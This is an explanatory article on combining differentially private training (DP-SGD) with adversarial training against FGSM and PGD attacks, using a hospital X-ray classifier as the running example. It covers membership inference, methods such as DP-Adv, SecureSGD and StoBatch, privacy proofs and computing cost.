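# Adversarial Training Combined with DP-SGD: Privacy, Robustness to FGSM and PGD, and the Role of Data Augmentation

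## Private training, adversarial examples and the reasons to combine the two defences

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) and adversarial training both change how a neural network is trained. DP-SGD limits how much the trained network can reveal about any single training example. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Researchers developed the two methods separately to address different threats, and a smaller group has since tried to combine them in one network.

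A hospital might train a network to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and let outside clinics send in images. For each image, the clinic gets back a diagnosis with a confidence score. The hospital then has two different things to worry about.

One risk is that the network leaks information about its training set. Suppose an outsider has a patient's X-ray and submits it to the network. Networks tend to be slightly more confident about images they trained on, so an unusually high score suggests that this patient was among the training cases. This kind of guess is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes the first such attack on machine learning models. The attacker trains "shadow" models, knowing which records went into each, and learns from them how the scores of members and non-members differ.

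The harm from revealing that someone was in the training set depends on who the training patients were. Membership in a collection of X-rays from the general public reveals little. But Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts how patients respond to cancer immunotherapy, where everyone in the training set has cancer. For each of seven clinical datasets, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients and measured how well the attack worked on each patient. On average, it did barely better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right. Larger networks exposed more patients. On one set of skin images, the attack was nearly perfect for about one patient in ten with a large network and for none with a much smaller one.

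The hospital also worries that someone will alter an X-ray before sending it in, perhaps for money. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagined an insurer that pays for a procedure only if an algorithm confirms the diagnosis, and a doctor who adds invisible noise to borderline images to get the confirmation. They then built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time, for collapsed lung, diabetic eye disease and melanoma. The collapsed-lung classifier classified 94.9% of clean test images correctly. All three scored 0% on images with alterations too faint for a human to see.

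### Differential privacy

Privacy in this field is defined precisely by comparing neighbouring datasets, which differ by the addition or removal of a single record. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a table of hospital admissions. An analyst wants the average bill, and the answer should hardly depend on whether any one patient's row is included. An exact average depends on it slightly, so the analyst receives the average plus random noise. When the hospital trains a network, the "answer" is the whole set of trained parameters, and the noise is added during training.

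Write M for the randomised training procedure, D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, and S for any set of possible outcomes. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

So adding or removing one X-ray changes the hospital's chance of getting any particular network by at most a factor of e^ε, give or take δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy.

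Consider an attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training set. If we ignore δ, seeing the network can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1 and 73% with ε = 1. With ε = 10 the limit is above 99.99%, which guarantees almost no protection. Even so, Ponomareva and colleagues report that people who train deep networks usually accept any ε up to 10, while database statisticians usually stay below 1.

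One defence of this looseness is that the bound has to hold against a very powerful attacker. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which set out DP-SGD in its standard form, assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure, can read every parameter and may control all the other training records. Most real attackers have less knowledge and control. Knolle and colleagues found that attacks on individual patients weakened as ε fell. But they also concluded that stopping the attacks takes stronger protection than researchers had thought, and that protecting everyone means treating all of one patient's scans as a single record. A guarantee for one X-ray does not hold at the same ε for a patient who contributed twelve.

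The parameter δ allows for rare outcomes in which the e^ε bound fails. In principle, part of the dataset could then become public. Ponomareva and colleagues note that with common methods, including Gaussian noise, a weaker bound still holds in these cases. Practitioners usually keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a random batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times. This puts privacy at risk because nothing limits the size of one example's gradient, so a single unusual X-ray can change the parameters enough to leave a detectable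 trace.

Abadi and colleagues cap each example's pull and then hide what remains under noise. With N training examples, an expected batch size B, a learning rate η and parameters θ, one step goes like this:

1. Put each example into the batch independently, with probability B/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C, the clipping norm, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖₂ / C).
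4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B, multiply by η and subtract the result from θ.
7. Enter the privacy cost of the step in a running account.

In a toy network with two parameters and C = 1, an unusual X-ray with the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, is clipped to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping doesn't change an ordinary X-ray's gradient of (0.3, 0.4), because its length is only 0.5. After clipping, adding or removing any one X-ray changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, so the noise is scaled to C to cover that largest possible change.

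With σ = 4, the noise would overwhelm the gradient from a batch of two. In a batch of 600, dividing by the batch size reduces the noise's standard deviation to under 0.007 per coordinate, while the average clipped gradient can be as long as 1. But every parameter gets its own noise, so in a network with a million parameters the full noise vector is still nearly seven times as long as the longest possible average gradient. Training makes progress only because the noise changes direction at random and largely cancels over many steps, while the gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction.

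Tracking the total privacy loss matters as much as adding noise. Each training step loses some privacy, and crude ways of adding up these losses overstate the total. Abadi and colleagues devised a method that gives a tighter bound, the moments accountant. Their example uses batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, or about a hundred passes over the data. For this same run, the best earlier method gives a bound of ε ≈ 9.34, while the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. After training, the hospital can use the finished network to answer any number of queries without further privacy loss.

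Private training reduces accuracy. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that performance usually stays acceptable at ε ≈ 10, especially for images, and often drops substantially at ε ≈ 1. In one chest X-ray study, the AUC (the chance that a diseased case scores above a healthy one) fell from 89.7% without privacy to 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and 84.0% at ε = 0.5. The drop was much larger in a study of skin images, where accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3.

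### Adversarial examples

Nothing described so far protects the hospital against the doctored X-ray, because differential privacy concerns changes to the training data and the doctor changes an image that the model receives after training.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could change a network's prediction at will. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even when they had been trained on different data. The weakness is not limited to early networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that it affects most convolutional networks.

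Two common measures of an alteration's size are the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel, and the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 image changes by 0.1, the l∞ norm is 0.1 and the l2 norm is 2.8. If only one pixel changes, by 1, both norms are 1. An l∞ limit therefore allows faint changes across the whole image, while an l2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels.

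The attack size γ is the largest alteration the attacker may make. Most papers on attacks call it ε, but papers on privacy use ε for the privacy budget. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) covers both subjects and uses ε for both. So "ε = 8" next to a table of image results could mean a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 or a rather loose privacy guarantee. Some papers also use δ, another privacy parameter, for the alteration itself. From here on, ε and δ refer only to privacy, and r is the alteration.

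Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For an image x with the correct label y, the altered image is

x′ = x + γ · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

Unlike training, which adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, FGSM holds them fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. It moves every pixel by the full γ, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss.

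A linear classifier shows why this works so well. Suppose it has three features with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and predicts +1 when the weighted sum is above zero and −1 when it is below. An input whose true class is +1 scores 0.3, so it is classified correctly. With γ = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first feature by 0.1, raises the second by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The total reduction is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, so the score drops to −0.05 and the prediction changes to −1. Any γ above about 0.086 would change it. The result also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. With an l2 limit of 0.1, the score can fall by at most about 0.23, and the prediction stays +1.

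A change of 0.1 might be noticeable with three features, but with many features the change needed can be too small to notice. This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. The damage to the score is γ times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of features. If an image has 50,000 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.01 per pixel, changing each pixel by 0.002 can lower the score by one point. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, although nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, FGSM with γ = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

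For a linear classifier FGSM is the best possible attack within an l∞ limit. For a deep network it is an approximation, since the gradient changes as the image moves and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and looks at the gradient again before each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π brings the image back within the limit whenever a step moves it outside. With an l∞ limit, Π clips each pixel to within γ of its original value. If a pixel started at 0.50, γ is 0.1 and three steps have pushed it to 0.62, Π sets it to 0.60.

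Finlayson and colleagues used this attack on their medical classifiers, with 20 steps and γ = 0.02. The 0% figures are for attackers with full access to the network. When attackers instead had to build the altered images on a separate network of the same design and transfer them, accuracy was 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gives some protection, but too little to rely on.

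### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to show the network such images during training, with the right labels attached. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ γ of loss(θ, x + r, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst alteration of an image within the limit, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters for which even that alteration does little harm. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on every image in a batch against the current network, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered images. Because this step changes the network, the next batch needs new attacks.

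Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, and training against a weak attack would make the network seem more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack can find a much worse alteration than PGD does. This is a conjecture supported by experiments, and a different kind of attack might do better.

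Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network used by Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% natural accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training with γ = 8 (out of 255) lowered this by about eight points, to 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 45.8%, so the network still misclassified more than half of the test inputs under attack. Digits are much easier to defend, and on MNIST, at γ = 0.3, natural accuracy was 98.8% and robust accuracy was 89.3%.

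Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Each figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the strongest attack, which may not have been tried yet. The attack used in training matters even more. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large γ learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every image in the same class, although the same networks learned to classify well with ordinary training.

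### Why anyone would want both

The hospital has both problems, and each method was designed for only one of them. DP-SGD bounds how much adding or removing one training record can change the network. Adversarial training is meant to limit how much a small change to the pixels can change a prediction. Both methods require that a small change to some input have a small effect, but a network can meet one requirement and fail the other badly.

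Using only one of the two defences may also worsen the problem that the other addresses. Boenisch and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, and their own tests suggest that DP-SGD can leave a network easier to fool. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, collects reports of harm in both directions and concludes that anyone who adds one protection should measure its effect on the others. Some audits already test both robustness and privacy. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, had AI agents audit clinical models, with resistance to FGSM and to membership inference counting towards a single score.

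The two methods are still awkward to combine. Adversarial training needs several extra gradient computations to alter each image, and DP-SGD needs a separate parameter gradient for every example, which is slow and uses a lot of memory even without adversarial training. Cresswell adds that the privacy accounting has to cover the altered copies too, because each comes from a real patient's scan.

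## How adversarial examples are generated inside DP-SGD

The most direct way to combine adversarial training with DP-SGD is to replace each training image with an adversarial version just before DP-SGD computes its gradient. *Practical Adversarial Training with Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* (Bu, Li and Zhao, 2021) proposed this method and called it DP-Adv. DP-Adv does not change DP-SGD's clipping or noise.

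### One step of DP-Adv

Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, give the algorithm in full. With current parameters θ and attack size γ, each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. For each example (x, y) in the batch, run an attack such as FGSM or PGD against the network as it now stands. The result is an altered image x′ within γ of x.
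3. Replace x with x′ and keep the label y.
4. Compute the gradient of loss(θ, x′, y) with respect to the parameters for each example, then clip, add noise and update θ as in DP-SGD.

Without parts 2 and 3, this is ordinary DP-SGD. The attack approximately solves the inner maximization in Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, and the other parts take one private step on the outer minimization. If an X-ray appears in 200 batches, the trainer attacks it 200 times, each time against different parameters.

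Adversarial training without privacy often uses the original image and the altered one side by side. In DP-SGD that would be a problem, because two separately clipped gradients from one patient could move the sum by 2C, and the noise would have to double to cover it. With one altered image in place of the original, the limit stays at C. (Averaging the gradients of several copies before clipping is another way to stay within it.)

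Suppose the input that scored 0.3 under the earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), was (0.4, 0.6, 0.2). FGSM with γ = 0.1 changes it to (0.3, 0.7, 0.1). Under the logistic loss, a standard choice for two classes, the parameter gradient has length 0.32 for the original input and 0.39 for the altered one, mostly because the classifier's error is larger on the altered input. With C = 0.3, clipping shortens both gradients to length 0.3, so the altered input no longer contributes a larger gradient to the update than the original would.

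Clipping preserves the gradient's direction, though, and in this example that is enough for adversarial training to help. With a learning rate of 1 and ignoring the noise, a step on the original input leaves the sum of the absolute weights at 3.5, while a step on the altered input reduces it to about 3.38. FGSM does more damage when that sum is larger, so training on the altered input has made the classifier slightly more robust to FGSM.

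The attack computes gradients with respect to the pixels, and DP-Adv neither clips these gradients nor adds noise to them. Clipping would make no difference to FGSM, or to PGD with an l∞ limit, because both use only the sign of the gradient and clipping changes only its length. Noise would flip some of the signs, and the network would then train against a weaker attack. The argument for leaving the pixel gradients alone is that they never reach the parameters directly. They alter one patient's image, which influences the network only through a gradient that DP-SGD clips and adds noise to like any other. Reviewers of the paper raised a privacy objection to this, as Thakkar and colleagues note, and the formal proof has to address it.

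### SecureSGD: noise in place of attacks

Two earlier methods, both from a group around NhatHai Phan, are far more elaborate. The first, SecureSGD, makes no adversarial examples during training. *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019) builds it on PixelDP, which applies the mathematics of differential privacy to robustness. PixelDP treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. It adds random noise to the image or to a layer inside the network, so that a small change to the pixels can change the average score of any class by at most a factor of e^εᵣ, apart from a small extra term like δ. The number εᵣ is a robustness budget and doesn't protect any patient's privacy.

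Suppose εᵣ = 0.5, and "collapsed lung" gets an average score of 0.7 while its closest rival gets 0.2. At worst, an attack within the limit divides the first score by e^0.5 and multiplies the second by e^0.5, which gives 0.42 against 0.33. The prediction still holds, so it can be certified. If the rival had scored 0.3, the worst case would be 0.42 against 0.49, and the prediction could not be certified.

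SecureSGD adds this noise unevenly to the network's first hidden layer for robustness. Before training, Phan and colleagues use a pretrained model to measure how sensitive the loss is to each unit in that layer, averaged over the training set. The units to which the loss is most sensitive get more noise, because an attacker can gain the most through them. Each training step then passes a batch through the noisy layer and otherwise follows DP-SGD, adding noise of equal strength to every coordinate of the gradient for privacy.

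Phan and colleagues argue that measuring the units does not weaken privacy, because the result only shapes the robustness noise. This argument is hard to accept as it stands, because the measurement uses the private images without protection and the noise it shapes affects every gradient in training.

The main computational load comes after training. A class's average score can only be estimated, so each certified prediction requires running the network many times with fresh noise. But SecureSGD was more accurate under attack than plain DP-SGD, by an average of 10.74% on MNIST and 3.8% on CIFAR-10, though its accuracy was still modest at small ε.

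### StoBatch: attacks built from noisy copies

The group's second method, StoBatch, does train on adversarial examples. In *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019) worried that an adversarial example made from a private image would reveal that the image was in the training set. They therefore add noise to the training images first and build the attacks from the noisy copies.

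1. **Add noise to the images.** This happens once, before training. In principle, the trainer can then reuse the noisy copies as often as needed without further privacy loss. The price is a worse picture to learn from.
2. **Sort the copies into fixed batches that never overlap.** Each X-ray sits in exactly one batch for the whole run. Together with the single draw of noise, this is meant to stop the privacy budget growing with the number of steps, as it does in DP-SGD. The trainer gives up the usual reshuffling.
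3. **Train the first layers as an autoencoder.** An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. This one is small, and other models can reuse it. Its hidden layer gets more noise, so that the later layers work from a private representation.
4. **Attack the noisy images in a second batch.** Several attack methods share the work, and the attack size is random at each step, so that the network meets many kinds of attack. The attacks use the network's own prediction as the label, because the true label is private.
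5. **Train the remaining layers on both batches.** This step needs the true labels. To protect them, StoBatch replaces the loss with a polynomial approximation and adds noise to the coefficients that contain labels. The approximation brings some error of its own, which Phan and colleagues bound.

The total privacy budget is the sum of four parts, one each for the noisy images, the autoencoder's hidden layer, its training objective and the labels.

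On MNIST, with ε = 0.2 and attacks of size 0.2, StoBatch reportedly reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 41.64% for SecureSGD. But the paper's settings imply that, at this privacy budget, the noise on each pixel has an average size of at least 29, which should completely obscure the digits. Pixels run from −1 to 1 in these experiments, so an attack of 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

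Taken literally, the pseudo-code adds the same noise pattern to every image. A network can learn to compensate for a constant pattern, which may be how this one tolerates the noise. Phan and colleagues write that the trained network needs this pattern to predict correctly. But if the pattern is constant, subtracting one noisy image from another removes the noise entirely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the noisy images are private.

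The CIFAR-10 results raise a separate doubt. After training against 200-step attacks, StoBatch averaged 45.25% accuracy across attack sizes from 0.05 to 0.5, with little variation. The largest of these attacks is about 64/255 on the usual scale. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained without privacy noise, scored 45.8% at 8/255. One possible explanation for such flat accuracy under attacks this large is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for the attacker but the network is still easy to fool by other means.

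Phan and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 42.59%, which would rule out gradient masking if the certificates were sound. However, they calculate the certificates from the full noise scale but use noise ten times weaker when testing on CIFAR-10. They maintain that this doesn't affect the bound, but a PixelDP certificate normally depends on the noise the network actually uses.

### What Bu, Li and Zhao claim for DP-Adv

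DP-Adv doesn't use the autoencoder, the polynomial or the noisy copies. Bu, Li and Zhao say that it works with any private optimiser and any attack, and the algorithm's structure supports this. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) explains that a private optimiser is any ordinary optimiser that receives the clipped and noisy sum of gradients instead of the usual one. DP-Adv finishes the attack before it computes the parameter gradients, and runs the optimiser only after it adds the noise. A trainer can therefore swap PGD for FGSM, or plain gradient descent for Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter), without changing anything else.

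They also claim better results than earlier methods. Thakkar and colleagues repeat the claim that DP-Adv is more accurate and more robust than StoBatch, and call it more practical. The results are not fully comparable, since StoBatch's guarantee has δ = 0 and its privacy budget is counted differently. If the doubts about StoBatch's noise are right, equal values of ε would not mean equal privacy either.

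A third claim concerns calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated network is 90% confident about each of a thousand X-rays, it gets about 900 of them right. Bu, Li and Zhao report that adversarial training and differential privacy can both worsen calibration, and that pretraining reduces the problem. This matters to the hospital because its clinics receive a confidence score with every diagnosis and may use it to decide on further tests. Bu and Zhang found that pretraining on public data also limits the loss of accuracy and robustness under private training.

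### The computing cost

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, in addition to the one pair of passes that DP-SGD already needs. Thakkar and colleagues used 10 steps on CIFAR-10, 15 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and 25 on MNIST, so each image needed 11, 16 or 26 pairs of passes per epoch instead of one. They trained for 200 epochs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 110 million pairs of passes, compared with 10 million for DP-SGD alone.

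These passes don't all take the same amount of computation. Each image's loss normally depends only on its own pixels, so one ordinary backward pass through the batch computes all the pixel gradients for the attack. But the images share the model's parameters, and an ordinary pass returns only the sum of their parameter gradients, whereas DP-SGD must clip each image's gradient separately.

In a network with a million parameters, at four bytes per number, one example's gradient takes 4 megabytes, and the gradients for a batch of 600 take 2.4 gigabytes. The pixel gradients for 600 CIFAR-10 images need only about 7 megabytes. The attack therefore mostly adds computing time, while the per-example gradients in DP-SGD also need a lot of memory. A trainer who runs out of memory can process the batch in smaller groups and add the noise once at the end, though this is slower.

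The extra training times from DP-SGD and adversarial training add rather than multiply. Suppose that a pass with per-example gradients takes three times as long as an ordinary one. Per image, DP-SGD then takes 3 units of time, adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes 11, and DP-Adv takes 13. Making adversarial training private would therefore take about 18% more time, while adding the attacks to DP-SGD would make training more than four times as long. Abadi and colleagues described the overhead of DP-SGD as manageable, but their training did not include attacks.

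Freezing a pretrained network and training only a final layer saves much memory. If that layer has 512 inputs and 10 outputs, each example's gradient contains about 5,000 numbers instead of a million. The attacks still take nearly as much computation, because each one has to backpropagate the loss through all the frozen layers to the pixels. Phan and colleagues add that suitable public data may not exist for very sensitive tasks, and that someone may have tampered with the pretrained network.

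Long attacks take a lot of computation under any scheme. With 200 attack steps and 600 passes through CIFAR-10, training with StoBatch's basic algorithm would have taken over 30 days, and Phan and colleagues cut this to about three days by distributing the work. Each certified prediction took 1,000 noisy runs of the network on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on MNIST. A network trained with DP-Adv makes each prediction in one run, but without a certificate.

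The version of DP-Adv that needs the least compute uses FGSM, which adds one forward and one backward pass. The savings may not be worthwhile, because networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large γ had no resistance to PGD.

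## Whether the combined training keeps its privacy guarantee: the proof and membership inference tests

The choice between FGSM and PGD affects training time and the network's robustness, but not its privacy guarantee. With the same noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, DP-Adv has the same (ε, δ) as plain DP-SGD. The proof takes only a few lines, but it assumes that the code follows the algorithm, and adversarial training makes some new implementation errors possible.

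### The proof

Let D be the hospital's dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one more X-ray, z. Suppose training has reached the parameters θ, and compare the next step on D with the next step on D′.

In DP-Adv, the whole contribution of an example (x, y) to the step is the parameter gradient g on its altered image, clipped to length C:

v(x, y, θ) = clip( g(x′, y, θ) ), with x′ = attack(x, y, θ).

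The attack on an X-ray uses only that image, its label and the current network. So every X-ray that D and D′ share contributes the same vector to both sums, which differ only by z's contribution. Clipping limits that contribution to length C, so adding or removing one X-ray changes the sum by at most C, as in plain DP-SGD. The usual noise is therefore enough to preserve the privacy guarantee.

The privacy proof doesn't depend on the attack, just as the proof for plain DP-SGD doesn't depend on what the gradients mean. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as an "information vector" for each example, clipped to length C and hidden under noise. The gradient on an altered image can serve as this vector. A poorly designed attack or a very large γ might ruin the network's accuracy, but it wouldn't change ε. Random starting points for PGD don't change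 ε either, as long as the trainer draws them separately for each image.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1, and one patient's gradient has length 2.4 on the original X-ray and 5.0 on the altered one. Clipping reduces either gradient to length 1, whereas without it adversarial training would more than double the size of this patient's contribution.

Now suppose the trainer wants to use both images. If DP-SGD clips the two gradients separately, removing the patient can change the sum by 2. If the noise stays the same, the noise multiplier is effectively halved, which roughly quadruples the privacy loss that the accountant adds for each step. The trainer can avoid this by averaging the two gradients before clipping. If the gradients are parallel, their average has length 3.7, and clipping shortens it to 1. Removing the patient then changes the sum by at most 1. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu,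 Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, called augmentation multiplicity, to train on several noisy or adversarial copies of an image with no additional privacy loss.

The argument above covers a single step. In a full training run, θ comes from earlier steps on the same private images, and the next attack uses θ. Adaptive composition allows each step to depend on the results of all earlier steps, provided the step would be private whatever those results had been. That argument holds for any θ, so DP-Adv meets this condition, and the privacy losses of its steps add up as they do in DP-SGD.

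A lemma by Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, fits this case even more closely. It covers a trainer who transforms the dataset before a step, choosing the transformation using only the private results so far. If the transformation always turns neighbouring datasets into neighbouring datasets, the total privacy loss is the same as without it. Modi and colleagues needed the lemma to let a trainer drop suspicious examples during training, but it also applies to DP-Adv. The attack alters each X-ray on its own, so two datasets that differ by one X-ray before the attack differ by one altered X-ray afterwards.

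Thakkar and colleagues suspected that the privacy of DP-Adv might not fit the standard definitions, because its training set changes at every epoch. They called for a rigorous analysis of such "dynamic" training, and the lemma provides one.

The guarantee does have a limit that DP-Adv shares with DP-SGD. It hides whether a patient was in the dataset, and it is weaker at hiding the diagnosis of someone whom the attacker already knows to be there. For that, the right comparison is between two datasets in which the same patient has different records. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, point out that two gradients of length C can face in opposite directions, so swapping one record for another can move the sum by 2C. In general, an ε of 3 for adding or removing a record implies only an ε of 6 for replacing one. Their attacks on trained networks did extract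 more than the add-or-remove figure would allow. (DP-Adv itself replaces every X-ray with an altered one, but it does so in both datasets, so this is not a replacement that the noise has to hide.)

### Why "post-processing" is the wrong name

Thakkar and colleagues give a different reason why DP-Adv should be private. They conclude from the post-processing property that "pre-processing the data has no impact on the privacy" of the model. The conclusion is right for DP-Adv, but it does not follow from that property.

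Once noise has made a result private, anyone can do any calculation with it without further privacy loss, provided the calculation doesn't go back to the data. This property, called post-processing, lets the hospital answer unlimited queries with its finished network and lets the trainer feed the noisy gradient sum to any optimiser. It doesn't cover the attack in DP-Adv, which comes before the noise and works directly on the private X-rays.

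No matching rule can exist for pre-processing. If a trainer replaced every image in a batch of 600 with whichever image is hardest for the network, one unusual X-ray could supply all 600 gradients, and removing it could change the sum by hundreds of times C. DP-Adv avoids this problem only because it processes each record separately.

Post-processing would be the right argument for StoBatch. Phan and colleagues build its attacks from noisy copies, so the attacks use no extra privacy budget if those copies really are private. DP-Adv has no private copies, so it needs the sensitivity argument instead. A trainer who attributes its privacy to post-processing may not realize that some changes would destroy it.

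### The group-privacy objection

Thakkar and colleagues report that reviewers objected that DP-Adv makes many adversarial images from one private image, using an attack that has no privacy protection of its own. Together, those images might leak more about the original than any one of them would.

Pradhan and colleagues give the standard formula for group privacy: a method that is (ε, δ)-private for one record gives a factor of e^(kε) for a group of k records, with a larger δ. An X-ray that appears in 200 batches produces 200 altered versions. If these counted as 200 separate records, an ε of 3 would rise to 600, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

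Each step uses at most one of the 200 versions, in place of the original X-ray, so they don't count as 200 separate records. Over a whole run, plain DP-SGD also uses the same X-ray 200 times and gets a different gradient each time, because the parameters keep changing. The final ε already counts every one of those steps, so applying the group formula as well would count them twice.

The objection would hold for a different design. If the trainer made 200 altered copies of every X-ray in advance, stored them as separate records and ran ordinary DP-SGD on the enlarged dataset, the reported ε would protect only one copy, and the patient's data would be a group of 200 records.

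The unprotected attack matters only if its results are released or leaked. An altered X-ray looks almost exactly like the original, so publishing a few examples to illustrate the training would expose those patients whatever the network's ε. The guarantee covers the parameters and anything computed from them alone, but not other by-products of training, such as saved adversarial images or a log of the loss on each patient.

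### What would break the proof

The proof fails if one patient's data can affect another patient's gradient except through the privately trained parameters. Modi and colleagues impose the same restriction on their filtering rules, which may score an example using that example and the current model but not a statistic of the whole batch.

Batch normalization, a standard layer in image networks, violates the requirement that each image affect only its own gradient. The layer rescales the signals from each image using the mean and variance over the batch, so every X-ray slightly affects the gradients of all the others. In the worst case, adding one X-ray could reverse 600 other clipped gradients, and the bound on the change in the sum would rise from C to 1,201C. The real change would be far smaller, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. DP-Adv has this problem in two places, since the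 network processes each image during the attack and again to compute the parameter gradient. Removing the batch statistics from only one of these passes doesn't fix the problem. Layers that normalize within a single image avoid it.

Some shortcuts for adversarial training cause a similar problem. To save time, a trainer may start the attack on one batch from the previous batch's alterations, or use one shared alteration for all images. The pattern computed from patient A's X-ray then becomes part of patient B's altered image. Removing A takes away A's gradient, of length up to C, and can also change B's gradient by up to 2C. B's alteration may then be passed on to other images in turn. Restarting from the same patient's own last alteration avoids this problem because it uses nobody else's data.

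Blending two people's images into one training example, as the augmentation method MixUp does, has the same effect. If A's X-ray goes into two blends, it influences two clipped gradients, and the noise has to be large enough to mask its influence on both.

Some comparisons between patients' records preserve the privacy guarantee. Modi and colleagues use a filter that drops the k highest-scoring examples, which requires ranking examples against each other. They prove that neighbouring datasets remain neighbouring after filtering, because one extra record can push at most one other record across the cut-off. This property needs a proof because it would not hold for an arbitrary rule.

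Tuning can also weaken the privacy guarantee, even when the training loop is correct. Bu and Zhang note that the clipping norm and the learning rate don't affect the ε of a run but greatly affect accuracy and robustness. DP-Adv adds γ, the attack's step size and the number of attack steps to the settings worth trying. If the hospital trains 20 networks with ε = 1 on the same patients and publishes the one that does best on private data, the simple bound for the whole search is ε = 20. There are tighter ways to account for the search, but reporting ε = 1 is wrong because it ignores the other 19 runs.

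### Dividing by the sampled batch size

The usual way of writing DP-SGD has another problem, which carries over to DP-Adv. The standard analysis covers the noisy sum of gradients, which the trainer then divides by a batch size before updating the parameters. If the divisor is a constant fixed in advance, the division is post-processing and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But in Thakkar and colleagues' pseudocode for DP-Adv, the divisor is the actual number of examples in the randomly sampled batch. That number depends on the private data, because it increases by one when z is included.

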